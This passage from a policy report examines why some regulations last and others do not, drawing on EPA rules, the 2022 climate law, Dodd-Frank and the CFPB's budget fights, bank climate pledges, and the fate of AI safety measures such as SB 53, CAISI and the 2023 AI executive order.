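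This is a clear case of policy feedback from regulation. The companies had already bought their filters, so repeal would have saved them little and could have made it harder to recover the cost from customers. The carbon rules for existing plants never led companies to make that kind of investment.

A Biden-era limit on soot has survived as well. Republican states and business groups challenged it, and the Trump administration asked the D.C. Circuit to throw it out, which would have spared EPA the work of repealing it. The court rejected both the challenge and the request in June 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national standards for common pollutants such as soot and to review them every five years. The act has no such explicit provision for carbon dioxide, so rules on carbon dioxide depend more on how each administration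 reads the law.

### How often courts blocked hurried repeals

If an agency repeals a rule without proper public comment or good reasons, a court can restore the old rule. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) tracks 278 legal challenges, up to January 20, 2021, to agency actions from Trump's first term that changed policy in areas such as the environment, health and immigration. It counts a case as a loss for the agency if the agency withdrew its action after someone sued.

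| Group of cases (some overlap) | Share the administration won |
|---|---|
| All cases | 23% (65 of 278) |
| Environment, energy and natural resources | 24% (34 of 139) |
| Deregulation of any kind | 16% (13 of 79) |
| Delays to existing rules | 6% |
| Rulings by Republican-appointed judges or majorities | 45% (40 of 89) |
| Rulings by Democratic-appointed judges or majorities | 16% (24 of 151) |

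Studies of earlier administrations found that agencies won about 70 percent of the time. The judges' politics clearly mattered, but the administration lost more often than it won even when the judges were Republican appointees.

Some of these defeats resulted from haste. Agencies skipped public comment, postponed rules without the legal power to do so, or ignored the benefits that a repeal would give up. Those lost benefits were a difficult problem even for a careful agency, because many Obama-era rules came with analyses showing that their benefits far exceeded their costs. Unless something had changed, repeal would do net harm by the government's own figures.

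By far the largest group of losses, though, came from agencies exceeding their statutory authority. According to an article in Bloomberg Law, agencies' success rate was 24 percent in disputes over notice and comment and 30 percent in disputes over statutory authority. The overall rate reached 25 percent in the spring of 2019 but was back at 23 percent by the end of the term. Better procedure alone would probably not have saved most of these actions.

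The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024), where Davis Noll had been litigation director, found that most major rules never face a court challenge. It therefore does not follow that courts block three-quarters of all repeals. The institute also found that presidents' success rates had generally been falling since Clinton, which makes 70 percent a high benchmark. The older studies also drew on a broader mix of published rulings and left out cases in which the agency gave up, though leaving out those cases raises Trump's rate only to 26 percent.

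A court defeat also delayed the Trump administration. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* reports that the administration's biggest environmental rules were still in litigation when Trump lost the 2020 election, which made them easier for Biden to reverse. Trump benefited from a similar delay in 2025, when the case over Biden's power-plant rule was still undecided.

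The second Trump administration has a somewhat better record. Stern, writing for the Association of American Universities, cites a Law360 review that counted 83 wins and 150 losses by January 12, 2026, a success rate of just over 35 percent. The count covers lawsuits over all kinds of policy, so it cannot show whether repeals have become more careful. In October 2026, D.C. Circuit judges sounded doubtful about how EPA had extended deadlines for cutting methane from oil and gas operations, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

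### Repeal by Congress

Congress can avoid most of this litigation by using the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel a recent rule. Three of the 15 rules Congress overturned this way in 2017 were environmental, covering coal-mining waste in streams, planning for federal land, and hunting in Alaska's wildlife refuges. A vote to cancel limits on methane from oil and gas wells on public land failed 49 to 51 because three Republican senators opposed it.

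In 2025 Congress overturned 22 rules. About 18 concerned energy, the environment or public land, counting broadly to include appliance efficiency standards.

Three of the 2025 resolutions canceled federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the rest of the country. Congress's audit agency had concluded that the waivers were not rules under the act, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed, but the Republican majority went ahead. This is a worrying precedent for state AI laws, though a limited one. California needs a waiver to regulate vehicle emissions because the Clean Air Act otherwise forbids states to do so. It needed no federal permission to pass SB 53, so Congress has no waiver to cancel.

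### The 2022 climate law

By contrast, the Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, mostly paid companies and households to adopt cleaner technology, through tax credits due to last about ten years. Its supporters expected the money to give the law defenders in both parties.

The law passed the Senate 51 to 50 through a budget procedure that senators cannot filibuster, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. Less than three years later, Republicans used the same procedure to cut it back. Their bill also passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4, 2025. Federal tax credits are statutes, but the filibuster does not protect them when one party controls Congress and the presidency and can agree on a budget bill.

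| Credit | What the July 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it after September 30, 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended it after 2025 |
| Wind and solar power plants | Limited it to projects that began construction by July 4, 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen | Moved the deadline to begin construction from the end of 2032 to the end of 2027 |
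| New nuclear and geothermal plants, and large batteries | Kept it in full for projects begun by the end of 2033, with new limits on ties to China and some other countries |
| Carbon capture | Kept it and raised the rate for some uses |
| Clean fuels, such as those made from crops | Extended it from 2027 to 2029 |
| Factories making clean-energy parts | Kept most of it, but ended support for wind parts after 2027 |

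Republican districts had received most of the new factory investment, around four-fifths by some estimates. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. But only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so at least 19 of the 21 must have voted for it.

The beneficiaries could not prevent the retreat, but their support helped secure better terms. The House version would have given wind and solar developers only 60 days to begin construction, but the final law gave them a year. Senators also dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects.

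Policy feedback only partly explains which credits survived. Nuclear power, carbon capture and crop-based fuels kept their credits, but Republicans had favored those industries long before 2022. The survival of the factory credit is better evidence of policy feedback, since the credit was new and its recipients were mostly in Republican districts. The electric-car credit is evidence against it, because that credit created demand for products from many of the same factories, yet Congress ended it within three months.

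The law's supporters were weaker than they might have been, partly because many factories were still plans or building sites in 2025, with few workers to lose their jobs. Repealing the credits also saved the government roughly $500 billion over ten years, which helped pay for tax cuts that Republicans wanted more. A subsidy stays tempting to cut for as long as the government is paying it, whereas the mercury limits became safer from repeal over time because companies had already paid to comply.

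### Energy Star

EPA started Energy Star in 1992 as a voluntary program. Companies can put its label on products that meet an energy efficiency standard. Congress wrote the program into statute in 2005, directing EPA and the Energy Department to run it.

Trump proposed ending Energy Star's funding in 2017, but Congress kept funding it. EPA planned to close the program in May 2025, but manufacturers, retailers and builders lobbied for it, and Congress funded it again for 2026. The label helps companies sell their products and costs the government little. The program's nearest equivalent in AI is CAISI's voluntary testing, which has no statute to keep it running.

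### How far the comparison carries over to AI

When EPA repealed the Clean Power Plan, the Clean Air Act still required it to regulate greenhouse gases, so Biden's EPA could write new rules. By contrast, after Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, no statute required any agency to limit the dangers of frontier models. The next president who wants to do so will have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

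Regulating under a general statute has also become harder. Besides the major questions doctrine, agencies now face *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. An agency that tried to regulate AI developers under a general statute today would face stricter review than EPA did in 2009.

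AI rules may prove more durable than climate rules, because AI has so far divided the parties less. The Senate twice split 51 to 50 on the climate law, but voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. If AI became as partisan as climate, its rules would lose that advantage.

The comparison is also too optimistic because AI changes quickly. A coal plant can run for 50 years, so a limit that EPA wrote in 2012 still applies to much of the same equipment. An AI developer replaces its best model within months, so a rule can go out of date much sooner. Developers also comply mostly by testing models and writing reports, which they must repeat for each new release. Power companies were indifferent to repeal because they had already spent $18 billion on filters, and AI developers have made no comparable investment.

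## Financial rules after the 2008 crisis

Congress wrote a new law to regulate finance after the 2008 crisis, whereas EPA had to regulate greenhouse gases under a statute from 1970. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act on July 21, 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The Senate had passed it 60 to 39, with three Republicans in favor. Its sponsors had a recent catastrophe and a large enough majority to defeat a filibuster, advantages that supporters of a federal AI safety law have lacked.

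The act runs to more than 800 pages. Its main parts did the following:

- They put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank. These banks had to plan for their own failure and undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession.
- They let a council of regulators place other large firms, such as insurers, under the Fed's supervision if their failure could endanger the financial system.
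- They gave the government a way to take over and wind down a large failing firm outside the bankruptcy courts.
- They barred banks from most trading for their own profit, a ban known as the Volcker rule.
- They required traders to put standard swaps, a type of financial contract, through a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both, so one firm's default does not pass straight to its trading partners.
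- They created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer products.

Republicans promised to repeal much of Dodd-Frank. In June 2017 the House passed a bill that would have done so, but the Senate never voted on it. Most of Dodd-Frank's text is therefore still law after 16 years, though some provisions have much less effect than they did at first.

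### Rules that came late or changed

Much of the act required agencies to write rules and left the details to them. The law firm Davis Polk counted 390 such requirements. By July 2016, six years after the signing, regulators had met 274 of them (70 percent) and had not proposed rules for another 80.

The act gave regulators nine months to restrict bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. They published proposals in 2011, 2016 and 2024, but had not finished a rule when Biden left office. The CFPB took until March 2023 to complete a rule on collecting data about loans to small businesses, and under new leadership it proposed narrowing that rule in 2025.

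Delay also gave opponents more opportunities to fight the rules. Section 1504 required the Securities and Exchange Commission to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments. A federal court threw out the commission's first rule in 2013. The commission wrote another in 2016, and Congress canceled it in February 2017 under the Congressional Review Act. As with the methane charge, Congress left the statute in place, so the commission still had to write a rule. It issued a weaker one in December 2020.

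Officials can also stop using a power without Congress repealing it. The council of regulators placed four non-banks under the Fed's supervision: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife won its release in court in 2016, and the council released the other three by October 2018.

Agency discretion sometimes strengthened the act. Regulators required the largest banks to hold more capital than the act demanded, partly to carry out Basel III, an international agreement. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The strength of a statute that leaves its main content to agencies depends on the people who run them, and in the first years after the crisis those people mostly wanted strict rules.

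### The 2018 change for mid-sized banks

Congress made its largest direct cut to the Dodd-Frank Act in May 2018, when it raised the threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Banks with less than $100 billion were exempt immediately. The Fed could still apply particular standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it thought those standards were needed.

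The change passed the Senate 67 to 31, with votes from 16 Democrats and an independent who sits with them. Many of its supporters did not oppose Dodd-Frank as a whole. Barney Frank, for whom the act is partly named, had himself said that the $50 billion threshold was too low. Regional banks with ordinary lending businesses were paying for stress tests and failure plans designed for Wall Street banks, and they had branches and customers in nearly every state.

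A fixed threshold makes this kind of campaign easier because firms just above it pay the same kinds of costs as the largest firms but can plausibly argue that they are much less dangerous. Law professor John Coffee expects laws passed after a crisis to weaken as public attention fades. Roberta Romano, also a law professor, argues that such laws should expire unless Congress renews them.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was one of the banks that benefited. Its chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015. At the end of 2018 SVB had about $57 billion in assets, just over the old threshold and far below the new one. It then grew very fast as technology companies deposited large sums, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, SVB disclosed a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew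 $42 billion on March 9 and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on March 10. Regulators closed the bank that day. It was the second-largest bank failure in American history at the time.

Whether the 2018 change contributed is disputed. In a review published that April, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first, and then the Fed's own supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and to force the bank to fix them. But he also found that the 2018 law, and the way the Fed carried it out, had lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

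The review's most concrete evidence concerns liquid assets, meaning cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly. Under the Fed's earlier rules, SVB would have had to hold enough of them to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Fed staff estimated that it would have fallen about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Months before the run, the bank would have had to hold more liquid assets or explain the gap to its supervisors.

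There are good arguments on the other side. SVB's customers tried to withdraw about 85 percent of its deposits in two days, far more than the liquidity rule was designed to cover. Stress tests might not have helped either, because the Fed's main scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates. Supervisors already had 31 open findings against the bank and could have acted on them even under the weaker rules. Randal Quarles, who had led the Fed's rewrite of the rules, rejected Barr's conclusion. Barr was not neutral either, since he had helped write Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official.

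The old rules would probably have exposed SVB's weakness earlier, but nobody can show that they would have prevented the failure. Congress was only partly responsible for loosening the rules. SVB had more than $200 billion in assets when it failed, and the 2018 law let the Fed keep stricter standards for banks of that size. The Fed chose in 2019 to exempt banks like SVB from the liquidity rule.

Both parties had voted to change the threshold, and Congress did not restore the old one even after this large bank failure, although some Democrats introduced a bill to do so within days.

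### How Congress tried to protect the consumer bureau

Dodd-Frank gave the CFPB two unusual protections because its drafters expected the bureau to have powerful opponents. A president could remove the director only for serious misconduct or neglect, and the bureau did not depend on Congress for its yearly budget.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026), the bureau's director decides each quarter how much money is "reasonably necessary" and asks the Fed for it. The Fed must pay, up to a yearly cap. Dodd-Frank originally set the cap at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, which were $4.98 billion, and raised it each year in line with an index of employment costs. The cap was $598 million in 2013 and $785 million in 2024. The act also bars the appropriations committees, which control most agencies' budgets, from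 reviewing these payments.

The Supreme Court removed the first protection in *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020, ruling that a president must be able to fire the director at will. The second survived a challenge from a trade group for payday lenders, which argued that the Constitution requires Congress to control spending more closely. A federal appeals court agreed with the group in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in May 2024, holding that a law only has to specify the money's source and purpose.

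The earlier defeat mattered more. Trump fired Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025, although Chopra's term ran until October 2026, and soon put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge. The funding system protected the bureau from a hostile Congress, but it depended on the director wanting the money. This weakness had already shown in January 2018, when an acting director from Trump's first term requested no money from the Fed and ran the bureau on its reserves for a quarter.

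### The bureau's budget since 2025

Vought stopped requesting money in 2025. The Fed had been operating at a loss since 2023, and in November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that the Fed therefore had no "combined earnings" from which the bureau could lawfully draw. On December 30, Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington ordered Vought to keep requesting funds. Banking Dive reports that he then requested $145 million but said he disagreed with the order.

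Vought later requested less for the CFPB. He asked for $75.8 million for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Vought requests $75.8 million for CFPB for 3rd quarter of fiscal year*, 2026) and, in July, $51.7 million for the fourth. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026), he told the Fed's chairman that the $51.7 million "does not reflect the amount that I believe to be reasonably necessary" and that he was requesting it to comply with the court.

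Congress had meanwhile cut the cap in the same July 2025 budget law that ended many of the clean-energy tax credits. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee first proposed a cap of zero. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules for budget bills, so Congress instead lowered the percentage in the formula from 12 to 6.5. That reduced the cap for 2025 by 46 percent.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Cap | Amount the bureau requested |
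|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $785 million | $729 million |
| 2025 | $823 million, cut to $446 million | $494 million, all before the change of leadership |
| 2026 | $467 million | $272.5 million |

The bureau requested only about 58 percent of its reduced cap in 2026. A director who wants to rebuild can request the rest, but cannot return to the 2024 level without a new law. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization, funding cuts, and litigation* (2026) calls the statutory cut "a durable constraint" for this reason, while noting that the bureau's underlying legal powers have not changed. None of the bills to abolish the bureau, set its cap at zero or restore the original cap had passed by June 2026.

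The litigation over funding continued after Vought's time as acting director ended on August 1 and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, succeeded him (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). In September a federal court in Oregon ruled for 22 state attorneys general who had sued over the refusal to request money. The court found the refusal unlawful and a violation of the separation of powers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). Two other judges had already ruled similarly (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

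The title of Minnesota's announcement overstates the victory. The court ordered the acting director to request "necessary" funding, but the statute lets the director decide how much is necessary. A judge can more easily reject a request for zero funding than a low one.

### Its staff and its work

In 2025 the administration also tried to dismiss about 88 percent of the bureau's employees, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026). The employees' union sued, and Judge Jackson blocked the mass layoffs in March. In August a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the administration, but the full court took up the case and the layoffs did not go ahead.

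The administration wrote a smaller plan in March 2026. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reports that on June 19 the full court sent the dispute back to Judge Jackson and refused to let the cuts begin in the meantime. The court did not decide how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026).

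Many employees left anyway. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that 679 people retired or resigned between January 2025 and July 2026, almost 40 percent of the staff. The 2026 plan would cut the workforce by 1,152 full-time positions, or 67 percent. These figures imply that the bureau had roughly 1,700 employees at the start of 2025 and 1,040 in July 2026, and would have fewer than 600 under the plan. This is why Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) describes the plan as eliminating about half of the remaining staff.

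The layoff case is on hold. In July both sides asked Judge Jackson to wait until the Senate had acted on Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, who could then decide whether he wanted the cuts. Her order against mass layoffs stays in force during the pause, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026). If the Senate has not confirmed a director by January 3, 2027, both sides must tell her the next day whether the pause should continue. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports that a committee advanced Johnson's nomination 13 to 11 on September 17. GAO's December report still described some of the bureau's plans as awaiting a confirmed director.

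Vought had warned that the bureau's money would run out in late 2026, but in July its chief financial officer told the court that it could now operate indefinitely at its current size. The departures had helped to close the gap between the bureau's spending and its lower cap without a mass layoff.

The bureau's work shrank more than its staff. GAO found that it had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case since adopting its new priorities, whereas it had previously started between 8 and 56 a year. The bureau said the changes would reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its authority. In the Associated Press report *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, Sweet (2026) wrote that the bureau had been largely inoperable since Trump's return and that much of its recent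 activity had been undoing earlier work.

Courts have kept the bureau open and funded, but they can do little to make it enforce the law vigorously, because they generally refuse to review an agency's decision not to bring a case. The bureau counts as severely diluted.

The CFPB's statute still made a difference. The employees' union and the attorneys general could sue because Congress had given the bureau duties and a source of money. CAISI's defenders would have no such basis for a lawsuit if a president closed it. The CFPB's next director will also inherit an agency with its legal powers intact and about a thousand employees, which is a much better starting point than asking Congress to create a new one.

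### A climate pledge by banks

Banks also made a voluntary pledge on climate change after the crisis. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, backed by the United Nations, began in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to bring the emissions of the companies and projects they financed to net zero by 2050. Each had 18 months to set its own targets for 2030 and had to report progress every year. Membership later passed 140 banks, including the six largest in the United States.

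The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within five weeks. Goldman Sachs went first, on December 6, 2024, a month after Trump won the election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed, and JPMorgan left on January 7, 2025, before Trump took office. Most said they would keep pursuing climate goals on their own. Wells Fargo abandoned its net-zero target less than two months after JPMorgan's exit.

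The timing suggests that the election mattered, but the pressure began earlier. In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six banks about their membership. Texas had passed a law against state contracts with firms that "boycott" energy companies, and its attorney general was reviewing whether members of the alliance could keep underwriting the state's bonds. House Republicans were investigating what they called a "climate cartel", on the theory that the banks' joint promise might break antitrust law, as a joint pause by AI companies might.

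Nine days before Goldman left, Texas and ten other states sued the investment firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. The banks were not defendants, and no court had ruled that membership was illegal, but their lawyers could see how a similar case might be brought against them. After the banks left, Texas ended its reviews of several of them. The election therefore probably added the prospect of hostile federal officials to a legal risk that was already growing.

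The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 the members voted to drop the requirement to align with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. Barclays said that the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work, since most global banks had gone. Each departure made membership less useful to the banks that stayed. The alliance suspended its activities in August and closed on October 3, 2025, less than four and a half years after it began.

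Banks could leave easily partly because membership had changed their lending so little. *Business as Usual* (2024), a study of bank lending in Europe by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut lending to the industries they had targeted relative to other banks. A bank that had reorganized its lending around the pledge would have had more to lose by leaving.

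### What lasted, and why some firms wanted it to

Central clearing is probably the most durable part of the Dodd-Frank reforms. Clearinghouses handled about 15 percent of the American swaps market in 2007 and about 75 percent by 2015. Trump's Treasury Department supported central clearing in its 2017 review of financial rules, while proposing many cuts to other rules. By then the large banks had built systems to connect to clearinghouses, and they would have needed those systems anyway to trade in Europe and Japan, which had adopted similar requirements.

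The largest banks have also kept their higher capital levels. Their highest-quality capital rose from about 5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12 percent by the end of 2017. Among the banks in the Fed's 2025 stress test, it was about 13 percent at the end of 2024. The 2018 law left the core requirements for the largest banks in place.

Large banks did not generally ask for full repeal of Dodd-Frank when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote to shareholders that year that his bank was not trying to throw out all of it. Some of the rules may have helped big firms against smaller rivals. Lloyd Blankfein, who then ran Goldman Sachs, told investors in 2015 that regulation and technology had raised the barriers to entering the business.

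Mortgage lenders wanted stability for a different reason. A CFPB rule gives a lender legal protection if a loan meets certain standards, so lenders had built their products and software around it. Trade groups for mortgage lenders, home builders and real estate agents had often disagreed with the bureau. But when payday lenders challenged its funding in the Supreme Court, these groups warned the justices that suddenly invalidating its rules could disrupt the housing market.

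What banks have already spent on compliance protects a rule only if complying is cheap from then on. A bank pays to connect to a clearinghouse once, but regional banks had to pay for stress tests every year, which gave them a reason to keep lobbying against them until 2018. Capital requirements also have a continuing cost, because banks generally find capital more expensive than borrowing. When regulators proposed in 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent, the banks fought the plan with lawsuit threats and television advertisements. Regulators offered a much smaller increase in September 2024 but had not adopted it when Biden left office. In November 2025 their successors loosened a separate limit on how much the largest banks can borrow.

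## Why some measures lasted and others did not

The legal form of an AI measure did not reliably predict whether it lasted. California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI act were both state statutes, but Colorado replaced its act before any company had to comply. The American AI testing institute was not established by statute, yet it continued after the executive order it was created to support had ended.

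| Measure | Instrument | Fate of its text | Fate of its function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order on AI | Executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Compulsory reporting ended; looser guidance for agencies continued |
| American and British testing institutes | Government offices without a statute | Renamed, never closed | Both still test models; the American one has stopped publishing its research |
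| White House and Seoul commitments | Voluntary pledges | Never formally withdrawn | Uneven compliance |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Voluntary pledge | Dropped in February 2026 | Anthropic paused some training that summer by choice |
| SB 53 (California) | Statute | In force | Duties apply, but the state says they did not cover the Hugging Face attack |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Statutes | Enacted; New York rewrote its law soon after signing | Duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
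| EU duties on the most capable models | Statute | Kept | Duties apply, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Statute | Postponed and narrowed | Not yet started |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Statute | Replaced in May 2026 | Never started |

A good explanation should account for pairs of measures that began alike and ended differently. There are few such pairs, and the measures in most of them differ in several ways, so the pairs can more easily weaken an explanation than prove one. It is also too early to say that any of these laws has lasted. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found that a law's chance of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs it, according to the political scientist Eric Patashnik, who cited their research in an interview with Grossmann for the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

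### How many people must agree to a repeal

Requiring wide agreement to repeal a measure protects it only if someone who must agree wants to keep it. Repealing a statute takes more agreement than revoking an executive order, but Colorado's legislature and governor agreed to replace their state's statute.

Foster, a political scientist, makes a deeper objection in a 2025 paper. Statutes may outlast orders because of who obtains them, even if a statute is no harder to undo. Foster's model has two stages:

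1. A group asks for a new policy while different parties control the presidency and Congress. A strong group can get a law. A weak one gets only what the president can do alone, which can move policy no more than a fixed distance.
2. The group's opponents then control both branches. The group now has its original strength plus whatever the policy has added to it, and the policy survives if the group is strong enough to resist reversal.

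When a policy does little to strengthen its supporters, laws outlast executive orders because the groups that won laws were stronger to begin with. But a policy that strengthens its supporters a lot can last even as an order, as in Foster's example of cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal drug law against cannabis markets that states had legalized. Trump's attorney general rescinded those instructions in January 2018, but enforcement had not visibly resumed two years later. Foster attributes this to the strength that the industry and its allies had gained in the meantime. By contrast, the ban on American funding for foreign groups that support access to abortion has created no comparable defenders, and presidents have dropped or restored it with each change of party since Reagan introduced it.

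The AI record fits Foster's account but can't confirm it. Safety advocates got an executive order in 2023, when they could not get a law through Congress. They got SB 53 through California's friendlier legislature, with Anthropic's support. Political support and legal form changed together, so either could explain the difference in durability. Lewis's comparison of agencies created by statute and by executive action has the same weakness.

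Still, the 2023 order probably ended faster because it was an executive order. If its reporting duty had been in an ordinary statute, Trump could have stopped enforcing it in January 2025, but he could not have repealed it the day he revoked the order. Repeal would have required Congress, where Republicans held fewer than the 60 Senate seats needed to overcome a filibuster.

### Money already spent

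Power companies did not want EPA to repeal the mercury limits, because they had already bought filters to comply. They had made no such investment to meet the carbon rules, which EPA repealed. Patashnik told Grossmann that lasting policies encourage businesses to make investments that are hard to reverse.

Anthropic's safety framework offers the closest comparison in AI between a measure that lasted and one that did not. The company removed its promise to pause but kept its commitment to test models, though it could have changed either at will. It already had the staff and methods for testing, whereas it had borne almost none of the burden of a pause, and that burden grew as competition increased.

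Past spending explains less of the AI statutes' durability. The largest developers had written safety frameworks before California required them, so SB 53 benefited from spending it had not caused. A company could also save money if the law no longer applied, because testing and reporting recur with each new model.

### Organized beneficiaries and fading attention

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the network of interests around the old policy and change the politics that follow. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes Patashnik's comparison of airline deregulation with the federal purchasing reforms of the 1990s. The purchasing reforms won over career staff, created new supporters among technology vendors, and abolished a forum where losing bidders could challenge contracts. But the old interest groups remained, including lawyers who specialized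 in these challenges, and the incentives of members of Congress had not changed. Patashnik therefore had doubts about how long the purchasing reforms would last.

Legal form cannot explain why some parts of the 2010 Affordable Care Act lasted and others did not, because all were in the same statute. The ban on charging people more for existing illnesses survived. The tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to control Medicare's costs did not, although economists involved in the design thought such measures were the most important for containing spending. Opponents of the act had an early advantage because some of its costs were visible at once, while major benefits took three or four years to arrive.

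No AI safety law has reorganized the interests around it in this way. Preventing a catastrophe benefits almost everyone a little, but the costs fall on particular companies. Patashnik warns that policies with this pattern are likely to run into trouble if the costs are large. Colorado's act is an example, because many businesses expected to pay and few of the people who would benefit knew it. SB 53's beneficiaries are just as scattered, but it costs less and applies to far fewer companies. Illinois may create a more organized group of supporters in 2028, when developers have to start paying independent auditors.

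Freitas-Groff found evidence that policies persist because attention to them fades, not because support for them grows. If he is right, a policy can last without organized defenders, which is an objection to this whole account.

Freitas-Groff and Patashnik may disagree partly because they studied different cases. Freitas-Groff studied hundreds of state policies on many subjects, while Patashnik chose sweeping reforms that threatened powerful groups. Those groups kept following the issue after everyone else had stopped. Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override AI laws, which makes these laws more like Patashnik's cases.

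Some less prominent measures may still have lasted because attention to them faded. The technical standards agency's risk framework and the budget office's guidance for agencies continued under Trump, while the order he had campaigned against did not. But both documents also had support in statute, so their low profile is not the full explanation.

### A level of government beyond the administration's control

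Trump could revoke a federal executive order but not a state law. State policies are less secure when they depend on federal permission, as California's vehicle-emissions standards did. SB 53 does not need that permission.

Some members of the president's own party also defend states' power to regulate AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws was delayed after news of a draft drew opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. The final version added limits to the federal override it sought.

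Measures that do not depend on the US federal government can still be changed or dropped by those who adopted them. Colorado rewrote its act, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Anthropic dropped its promise. The Trump administration put pressure on Colorado and had threatened the EU over other technology laws, but there were also substantial objections to the measures within Colorado and the EU.

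### Support from both parties

Patashnik cites another finding from Ragusa and Birkhead, that later Congresses are more likely to repeal partisan laws than bipartisan laws that passed with as many votes. For example, a law supported by everyone in the majority party is more likely to be repealed than one supported by half of each party.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied whether later laws amended major acts of Congress. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. A unified coalition can write a law that protects its preferred policy, while a diverse one has to include compromises that its members may later want to revisit. They also argue that complex laws are more likely to change because their effects are uncertain at first, and that later majorities have more opportunity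 to reopen divisive laws.

The findings are compatible if support from both parties makes full repeal less likely but amendment more likely. Dodd-Frank fits that only loosely, because it escaped repeal despite passing with few Republican votes. Its largest direct cut, in 2018, had support from both parties. Bipartisanship does not reliably protect a law, since agreement between the parties makes change easier when both want less regulation. In Colorado, a bipartisan group wrote the replacement for the state's AI act.

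Opposition to federal override has been the clearest help to AI measures, as in the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium. That coalition protected the states' power to regulate AI without its members having to agree that SB 53 was a good law.

### Staff and skills that a new government wants

The American testing institute best supports this explanation. It employed people who could test frontier models, and a new administration could use that scarce skill for its own purposes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that testing and research continued in July 2026. The staff then included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI.

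But the center lost much of its independence. According to Transformer, the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, four days into his job in April 2026. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with three companies, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. A letter from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites reports that the White House also ousted Burns's successor, Chris Fall.

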